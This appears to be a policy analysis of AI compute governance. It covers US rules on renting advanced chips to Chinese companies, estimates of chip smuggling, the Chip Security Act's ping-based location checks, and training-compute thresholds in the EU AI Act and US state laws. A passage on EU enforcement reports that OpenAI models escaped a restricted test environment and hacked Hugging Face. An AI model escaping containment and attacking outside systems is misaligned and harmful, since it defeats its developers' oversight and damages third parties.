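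Operators then have to add up the compute restricted companies use across all linked sites, and watch for changes. Ignorance is a limited defence because "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. Chip sellers have to make similar enquiries about the data centres they supply.

The exemption for recommender systems depends on what the chips are used for. Billing records show who rented the chips and for how long, but not whether they were recommending videos or training a language model. Both jobs can keep many chips busy for long periods. An operator can ask the customer to certify the use, or it can inspect the work more closely. ByteDance and Alibaba have huge recommender systems, so they could legitimately use the exemption, but an operator would find it hard to tell if they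 used the same chips for something else.

### Cloud providers as intermediaries

These duties put the operator between the government and the AI developer, much as anti-money-laundering law does with banks. Lennart Heim and colleagues developed this idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), arguing that cloud providers could protect models and hardware from theft, keep records, check what customers are doing, and cut off those who break the rules. The November rule relies mainly on checking who the customers are.

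This arrangement helps regulators because there are far fewer large cloud providers than customers, and the providers already keep detailed records. A provider can also cut off a customer's access immediately, whereas the US government has little control over a chip once it reaches China. This is an argument for renting chips to Chinese companies under supervision rather than selling them H200s. The United States has instead restricted rentals while continuing to license some sales.

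One weakness of this arrangement is that providers earn money from the customers they are supposed to question, so a small company with one big Chinese client may not check carefully. The arrangement also doesn't help with developers that own their data centres, such as Google and SpaceX, because no outside provider checks on them.

### The government's reasons

BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". If a Chinese company needs a licence to buy advanced chips anywhere in the world, it makes little sense to let the company rent thousands of the same chips freely. BIS argues that this much computing power could train or run models that help to develop weapons of mass destruction, coordinate cyberattacks or spread disinformation. (The rule calls them "Super Intelligence" models, because a recent executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence".)

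The argument from consistency is strong. The argument from military risk depends on what the renters do, but the limit applies equally to a weapons laboratory and a company that makes a shopping assistant. Case-by-case review lets officials treat them differently, if they can find out enough about the applicant.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write. BIS will have to enforce a rule that other officials designed, though the unusual authorship does not make it less valid.

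### Objections

BIS's legal authority is easier to question because of its own advice from 2009 and 2014, and because the House has passed a bill that would give BIS power over remote access. By regulating the chips, BIS doesn't have to claim that a rental is an export. This reasoning is strongest for new shipments and weaker for chips that a foreign company bought lawfully years ago. Morrison Foerster describes some of the rule's claims about earlier data-centre projects as "contestable". BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice and comment before the rule took effect. The act also exempts BIS's decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review, so a challenge in court would be difficult.

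The checks will cost money, and small operators will find them harder to afford. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, Wise (2026) expected the bill to require closer customer checks and records of individual transactions, and the November rule already requires much of this work. Customers also lose some privacy. A company may not want its cloud provider, which may also be a competitor, to know who owns it or what it is training. The limit of 760 H100s spares most customers the closest scrutiny, but an operator still has to learn enough about smaller customers to notice if several belong to the same group.

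The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that restrictions on remote access would probably hold back AI development in the United States. If only American cloud companies had to check their customers, as in the 2024 proposal, Chinese developers could switch to foreign providers. The November rule largely avoids this problem because it applies to operators of the controlled chips regardless of nationality. A Chinese developer would have to find a provider with other chips, and Huawei cannot make enough even for China. In the five named countries, the rule may help American cloud companies because local competitors have to wait for licences.

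SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of the delayed business may resume if BIS grants licences. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to do more training in China and keep running models abroad, which fits how the limit works.

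China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies. It threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to the Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The threat came days before a meeting between Presidents Xi and Trump, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*.

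Enforcement is likely to be the hardest part. A cluster of 760 H100s needs only about one megawatt, so it could occupy part of an ordinary data centre and would not stand out in a satellite image. To find an illegal rental, BIS would need an operator's records, an informant or help from the local government. It has tried to secure that help by threatening import restrictions or stricter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. It has also threatened to put companies involved on the Entity List, which would require suppliers to get a licence to send them American goods.

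Stricter rules on renting also make smuggled chips more valuable. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total have reached China, well above the IT power of Colossus 2. An operator's customer records are of no use to BIS if the chips have already been moved out of the data center.

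## Checking where chips are: the Chip Security Act

Smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate cited in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview about research at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). That is more than twice the number of H200s that China was reportedly willing to admit under US licences. The US Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters verify where their chips are after selling them.

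### How many chips reach China illegally

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed public estimate.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years | 90% range for both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 169,000 | 280,000 | 466,000 | 211,000–1.1 million |
| H100-equivalents | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

Each figure is the middle of its own set of simulations, so the figures for the two years do not add up exactly to the total. The smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's AI compute, and they have about 60% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Capacity grew faster than the number of chips because, by Epoch AI's estimate, about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell generation.

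Epoch AI estimated these figures in two ways and combined the results. The first method starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have gone missing from legitimate trade. The known cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for nearly 90% of that capacity. In the larger case, the US Justice Department has charged employees of the American server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of equipment, of which the indictment explicitly states that $510 million reached China. The second case involves Megaspeed, the Singaporean company suspected of renting chips to Chinese customers. Press reports say it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centres. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 are. Most of the allegations on Epoch AI's list have yet to be tested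 in court, though one smaller case ended in a plea deal covering 1,776 H100s.

The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The total would be about 350,000 H100-equivalents if the known cases were 80% of it, and 2.8 million if they were 10%. Epoch AI's best guess is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It then reduced the resulting total to a middle estimate of 530,000, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China.

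The other method uses sales inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. There may have been from 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, and each may have sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips. The middle estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents.

Part of it comes from an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) found 132 offers of restricted chips on three Chinese websites, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but called the data patchy and probably unreliable. It estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. The two studies agree fairly well, but their agreement is weak confirmation because they share a method.

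SemiAnalysis's more recent estimate, 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted chips, would be roughly 700,000 to 1.2 million chips, depending on the model. Researchers who rely on shipping records find far less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, or about 0.5% of the sum in the Supermicro case. Large-scale smuggling has almost certainly happened, but estimates of its size depend heavily on a few big cases and on guesses about the rest.

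Nvidia's account has changed. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he had probably become aware around 2025 that some chips might be reaching China illegally. According to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), he gave evasive answers when senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he could not be held responsible for his customers' sales. Nvidia had reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia chips from other sellers.

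A chip often passes through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and BIS has few ways to follow it. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some high-risk shipments. These devices can help build a criminal case by showing where a shipment went, but BIS also needs to know where the chips are a year later.

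### What the bill would require

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a matching bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

Its supporters then sought to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that the Senate's version would include it, along with two other bills that would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed all three for the first time on the day of Huang's testimony, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures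 for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed. McGuire expects Congress to pass the measures by the end of the year.

The details here come from the version of the bill that Representative Bill Huizenga, one of its sponsors, offered in June 2026 as an amendment to the House's defence bill. Negotiators may have changed them since. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) covers AI chips already under US export controls, and computers containing them, if their makers designed or marketed them for data centres. It exempts ordinary processors, network switches and any chip inside the United States.

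Each chip that a company exports, or transfers abroad, would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it to China or another country under a US arms embargo. The bill allows several kinds:

- regular inspections or stock counts at the customer's site;
- regular statements from an American company, or another that the Commerce Department trusts, that it still controls all the chips and can account for them;
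- "ping-based" location checks, which time a signal between the chip and a trusted server;
- anything else that the department finds can demonstrate with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For instance, Microsoft might only have to certify that it still controls its chips in the UAE, while a little-known company in South-East Asia would have to accept location checks or inspections.

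| Step | Deadline after enactment | If enacted in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on suitable mechanisms | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Proposed rules | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rules, with mechanisms required | 1 year | December 2027 |
| First review of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms required, if the department wants them | Up to 2 years after the review | December 2030 |

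The original bill gave the department only 180 days to require the first mechanisms. *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a redraft from July 2025, extended this to a year. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the new deadlines are far too slow for the pace of AI development. The delay matters because the stock of chips is growing fast. If half of all AI computing capacity is less than nine months old, half of the capacity in use in September 2028 would still predate the rules. The bill also appears not to reach chips already abroad unless their owners transfer them again.

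Reporting duties have become weaker too. The version the House committee approved in March, which Rehman quotes, said the final rule "includes" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. Huizenga's version says the rule "may include" one. The duty would also cover signs of tampering, and companies would have a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before reporting. If the department left this duty out, an exporter that discovered thousands of chips had stopped responding would not have to report it under this law. The department could also choose to keep a register of every exported chip, with its location and current user. Rehman would make the register compulsory, partly because it could later help verify an international treaty.

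The department could waive any of the requirements if it found that they put American companies at an undue disadvantage and harmed national security, and that its other powers had not solved the problem. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis.

### How a ping shows where a chip is

The ping method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum.

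1. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature, which proves that this particular chip replied, and measures how long the reply took.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be:

maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × 200 km per millisecond

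A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 10 ÷ 2 × 200 = 1,000 km away. If the landmark is in Singapore, that rules out all of mainland China. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, could not reply in less than 26 milliseconds.

Delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. They occur because cables do not run in straight lines, and because network equipment and the chip itself take time to handle the message. A chip 300 km from a landmark might take 6 milliseconds to reply instead of 3, which would show only that it was within 600 km. That is enough to rule out China if the landmark is in Singapore, but near the Chinese border the landmark has to be close to the data centre, since each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the possible distance. Using several landmarks in different directions narrows the area, because the chip must be within range of all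 of them.

A fast reply therefore proves that a chip is near the landmark, but a slow reply or no reply doesn't prove that it is in China. The chip may be broken, switched off or disconnected from the internet. Meta's training run on 16,384 H100s had 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs, nearly one for every hundred chips. If 1% of a million exported chips weren't replying at any given time, someone would have to account for 10,000 chips. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would require only ten more staff at BIS, so most of this work would fall to the companies.

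Ping systems also depend on the keys staying secret. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes recognising each chip by its physical characteristics instead. This approach has worked in small tests.

Satellite positioning is more precise than a ping, but its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that they are also easier to fake. The ping's lower precision is a slight advantage for law-abiding customers, because the ping shows that a chip is in the right part of the world without revealing the exact building.

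### CSET's comparison of the methods

In October 2026 three CSET researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, published a study of how well different methods would work. Tavenner's interview with Feldgoise describes the five categories they examined: inspectors' visits, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, pings, and estimating a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

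The researchers judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only inspectors' visits and pings met all four criteria. The other methods all failed on security, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. CSET recommends that BIS at first accept any method that meets the criteria. The bill is looser because it also accepts American companies' own statements about the chips they control.

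The researchers compared the two remaining methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, calculating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. This is plausible, because a server can ping thousands of chips every day at almost no extra cost, while each inspection requires staff and travel.

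The result ranks two methods but doesn't show how much smuggling either would stop. Feldgoise says that pings have "serious limitations" and that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost and risk would deter. The number of smuggled chips is also unknown, so it is hard to say what a given detection rate would achieve. He expects location checks to produce leads for investigators, who would still have to find out what had happened. For that reason, CSET favours pings backed by a few inspections.

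One clear advantage of inspections is that an inspector can see the chips and ask questions about them. Nvidia found a gap of 50,000 GPUs when it counted Megaspeed's equipment, but by then Megaspeed had been importing chips for years. Regular pings might have revealed the gap much sooner. An operator that knows the date of an inspection also has time to prepare. Rehman points out that the bill provides only for "periodic" inspections and argues that they should be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are.

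### Is it feasible, and what would it cost?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill and a former physicist, said that Nvidia's experts had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

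Nvidia's actions are better evidence. Just before Huang's testimony, the company announced that foreign "neoclouds", which specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by BIS. The industry will find it hard to keep arguing that location checks are infeasible when its largest company requires them of its customers.

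Critics also warned that redesigning a chip takes two or three years. The bill now avoids this delay because it does not direct the Commerce Department to require physical changes to hardware. According to Transformer, Nvidia's documentation shows that recent processors already contain the necessary key, and researchers have demonstrated the ping method on H100s using ordinary Google cloud servers. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes methods that the government could introduce in about a year.

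Transformer cites IAPS estimates that the necessary software update would cost less than $1 million and that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each. The landmarks would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, and the upper figure would buy roughly 400 to 500 H200s. These estimates come from researchers who favour location checks, and they leave out the cost of investigating chips that don't respond.

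The Congressional Budget Office estimates the cost to the government at $12 million up to 2031. It puts the cost to companies at less than $214 million a year, but that figure covers only answering the department's requests for information. It leaves out the cost of the mechanisms themselves, because US law does not count the conditions of an export licence as a mandate.

### Back doors and kill switches

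The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features would give attackers a new way into American chips and the systems that depend on them. Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely.

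Supporters reply that the ping method needs neither. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms", but this overstates the text. The bill says only that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that may hinder how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that meaningfully weakens its security. (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The bill does not limit the department's other powers or stop a manufacturer from adding a kill switch.

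The security objection is partly valid even without a kill switch. A chip that answers pings runs software that accepts outside messages, and a flaw in that software could affect millions of chips at once. But the software only has to sign a short number and return it, and doesn't need to read the customer's data or control the chip's work. The risk should be small if the companies keep the feature this simple and let outsiders test it, but much larger if they build it into a broader system for managing chips remotely.

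Critics also fear that foreign customers will stop trusting American chips. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) describes how China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over claims that its H20 chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied putting back doors or kill switches in its chips. The Chinese government has also denounced the attempt to add the chip bills to the defence act, which *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) calls an escalation of the two countries' technology rivalry.

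Buyers have few alternatives while Huawei cannot meet demand even in China, and G42 has already accepted American monitoring to get chips. The loss of trust could hurt Nvidia more once good Chinese chips are plentiful. The bill could also benefit customers, since the department must consider whether countries could receive chips under looser export rules if the chips have security mechanisms. A country such as Malaysia, which has needed a licence for every advanced chip since November, might benefit.

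### What a location does not reveal

BIS can know where a chip is without knowing who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A ping would show the same location in both cases. To distinguish them, BIS has to rely on the data centre's customer records, as it does under the new rule on renting, or on devices that check what a chip is computing, which are at a much earlier stage of development.

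Location checks would also do little about chips that China obtains directly from manufacturers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports allegations that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. If the allegations are right, that is several times as many chips as Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China in 2024 and 2025, though Huawei's chips are less powerful than Nvidia's best. The bill would place no duty on TSMC, because it exempts manufacturers that only make chips to other companies' designs.

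## Training-compute thresholds in law: the EU AI Act and its American counterparts

Some laws regulate AI models directly instead of tracking chips, and use a model's training compute to decide whether its developer has extra duties. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules of this kind and sets its main threshold at 10^25 FLOP. American laws and proposals have mostly used 10^26 FLOP.

### Why lawmakers count operations

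A law that applies only to the most capable models needs a quick way to identify them. Tests for dangerous abilities are slow and expensive, and they cannot be run until a model exists. Training compute can be calculated with simple arithmetic, and developers can estimate it before training starts because they have to reserve the chips in advance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the EU's executive interprets the AI Act, add that training compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, but also call it "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

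A threshold spares small developers because reaching it is expensive. The table assumes H100 chips at 40% utilisation and $2 an hour.

| Training compute | Cost of the final run | A model above this level | A model below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | $140,000 | GPT-3 | AlphaFold 2 |
| 10^25 FLOP | $14 million | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek V3 |
| 10^26 FLOP | $140 million | Grok 4 | Llama 3.1 405B |

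A medium-sized company could afford a training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but few university groups could. The Chinese developer MiniMax spent roughly $32 million on final training runs in a year, which would pay for one or two runs of that size but is far too little for one at 10^26 FLOP.

### How the EU's thresholds work

The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that developed it and offers it in the EU, wherever that company is based. As a first test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission raised the threshold to this level after a public consultation because it decided that the smaller models among its examples were non-commercial research projects that the law was not meant to cover.

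Whether a model is general-purpose depends on the range of tasks it can do as well as its training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a versatile model may be general-purpose even if it was trained with less than 10^23 FLOP.

Providers of general-purpose models must document how they built them, give information to companies that build products on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Free, open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

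The stricter duties begin at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Above that level, the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act classifies such a model as having "systemic risk", because it could harm public health, safety or fundamental rights on a large scale. Open-source models above the threshold get no exemption.

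Under the Act's preamble, the total is cumulative and includes the computation used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. The Commission treats any later development by the same provider as part of the same model, even after release. If a company uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and another 3 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its scores, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the stricter duties apply. Small experiments before the large pre-training run appear not to count, because the model's lifecycle begins with that run.

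Providers should estimate a model's total training compute before the main run begins, and may base the estimate on the hardware or on the model's design and data. If they expect to pass 10^25 floating-point operations, they have two weeks to notify the Commission, so a notification can arrive months before the model is finished. It must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold must track its compute in case the plan changes.

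A provider can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It might submit actual or forecast benchmark results to show that the model will fall well short of the best models. The burden of proof is on the provider. Safety measures do not help its case, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage a systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none. The duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees with the provider, the duties end, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

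The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the model's size, its data, its benchmark scores and how many people use it. The Commission's research centre has proposed a way to measure the number of users, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. A widely used model could then receive scrutiny even if it was trained with little compute. After six months, a provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation.

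The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the duties that follow from systemic risk. The provider must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that could arise from its development, sale or use;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect both the model and the computers that hold it from theft and attack.

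The compute figure only determines who has these duties. Whether a model is safe enough depends on the tests and on how the Commission judges them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order a provider to reduce risks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) notes that a company can be fined merely for refusing a request for information.

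Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A fine of 3% of that would be about $1 billion, as much as the company spent on compute every nine or ten days that summer. The Commission's power to restrict a model's sale in the EU, or to have the model withdrawn, is probably a stronger threat than the fine.

So far, the European Commission prefers to hold "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and keep its formal powers in reserve, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Most of the companies concerned have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to meet the duties. Models on sale in the EU before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

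The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. An EUR-Lex text sets out how the Commission can bring in independent experts to evaluate models, which should ease the shortage.

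An early incident showed that the Act's coverage of models before release is unclear. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relays a New York Times report that this fell into a "murky area" because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The Commission's guidelines suggest earlier coverage, since they start a model's life, and with it the continuous duty to assess systemic risk, at the main training run. But the duties apply to a company that puts a model on the EU market. The Commission can therefore learn about a dangerous model early through the threshold without having clear authority over what happens in the developer's laboratory.

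### Has the Commission changed the figure?

The EU AI Act's threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, the figure negotiators agreed on in late 2023. It was close to the frontier then. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, twice the threshold. Its estimate for Grok 4 is 25 times higher than for GPT-4, so a threshold at half of Grok 4's training compute would be about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

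The Commission can change the threshold through a "delegated act", a measure it adopts itself under powers the law gives it. Article 51, as published on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to do this when a change is necessary for the threshold "to reflect the state of the art".

France and Germany have pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that experts including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but by April it had not committed to a new figure, according to Bertuzzi (2026), *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. In May the EU adopted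 a law amending the AI Act. The law postponed deadlines for high-risk AI systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a September paper on regulating the use of AI models, still lists 10^25 as the figure in force, and no change has been reported since.

The Act uses a fixed compute threshold to identify models with "high-impact" capabilities, but the Commission's guidelines state that this term does not refer to a fixed level of ability and that the bar will rise as models improve. A new model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore presumed to be among the world's most advanced, though it used about 3% of Grok 4's training compute. Its developer has a good case for rebutting the presumption, but still has to prepare that case, and the AI Office has to read it.

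### The American thresholds

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first to set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Developers of models trained with more compute than that had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP, because officials feared that a much smaller model could help someone design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

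The order also covered hardware. Anyone who owned or acquired a large cluster had to report its location and computing power if its chips were in one data centre, had fast connections and could reach a theoretical 10^20 operations per second. In H100s, using the speed for 16-bit numbers, that is:

10^20 ÷ (990 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 H100s

The order did not specify a bit length for the operations it counted. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so about 50,500 of them would have reached the reporting threshold at 8 bits, or about 25,000 if they also used the technique for skipping zeros. The TPP measure in export rules avoids this ambiguity. If the threshold is read as counting 16-bit operations, Colossus 2 has eleven times the reportable capacity.

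The cluster threshold did not fit the model threshold very well. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 101,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, but developers are willing to train for longer, and 29,000 H100s could reach it in 100 days. On the 16-bit reading, the owner of the smaller cluster would not have had to report it, though the developer would have had to report the model.

State law has since adopted the federal threshold. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They must publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks.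 The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature originally passed it in June 2025, applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, partly by adopting that law's $500 million revenue test. The New York act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

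A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in Congress in September 2025 also sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers of models above that level would have to submit them to an Energy Department testing programme before release, or could face fines of at least $1 million a day. These requirements would be much stronger than those in the California and New York laws, which do not require developers to get government approval before releasing a model.

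| Law or proposal | Compute threshold | Company size | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Any | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| US order of October 2023 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological models; clusters of 10^20 FLOP/s | Any | Report to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Full duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety plan, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
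| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Above $500 million in revenue | Similar to California's | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10^26 | Any | Federal testing before release | Not law |

The tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds matters most for companies just behind the leaders. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU's threshold but below all the general American ones. The latest models from the largest American developers are probably above all of them.

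### How many models cross each line

Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to pass that level within months. If 40 did, the AI Office's evaluation unit would have fewer than one person per model.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects model counts for higher thresholds. The first model it found above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025.

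| Models above 10^26 FLOP | By the start of 2027 | By the start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative scenario | About 10 | 61 |
| Median scenario | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive scenario | About 80 | 528 |

Epoch AI made the projection in three steps. It first estimated the compute of the largest training run in each future year from spending on hardware, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then estimated how the training compute of other models would be distributed below that maximum, based on the pattern since 2010. Finally, it projected how many models would be released each year, drew that many at random from the distribution, and counted those above the threshold.

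In the median scenario, the number of new models grows 18% a year, while the compute of the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold every 18 months. A threshold that only the largest run can pass today would therefore be a tenth of the largest run's compute 18 months later, and many more companies could reach it. By 2030, 10^26 FLOP would be an ordinary amount for a notable model. A higher threshold would only delay this. Epoch AI expects the first models above 10^27 FLOP about a year after the first above 10^26, and more than 100 models above 10^27 by 2030.

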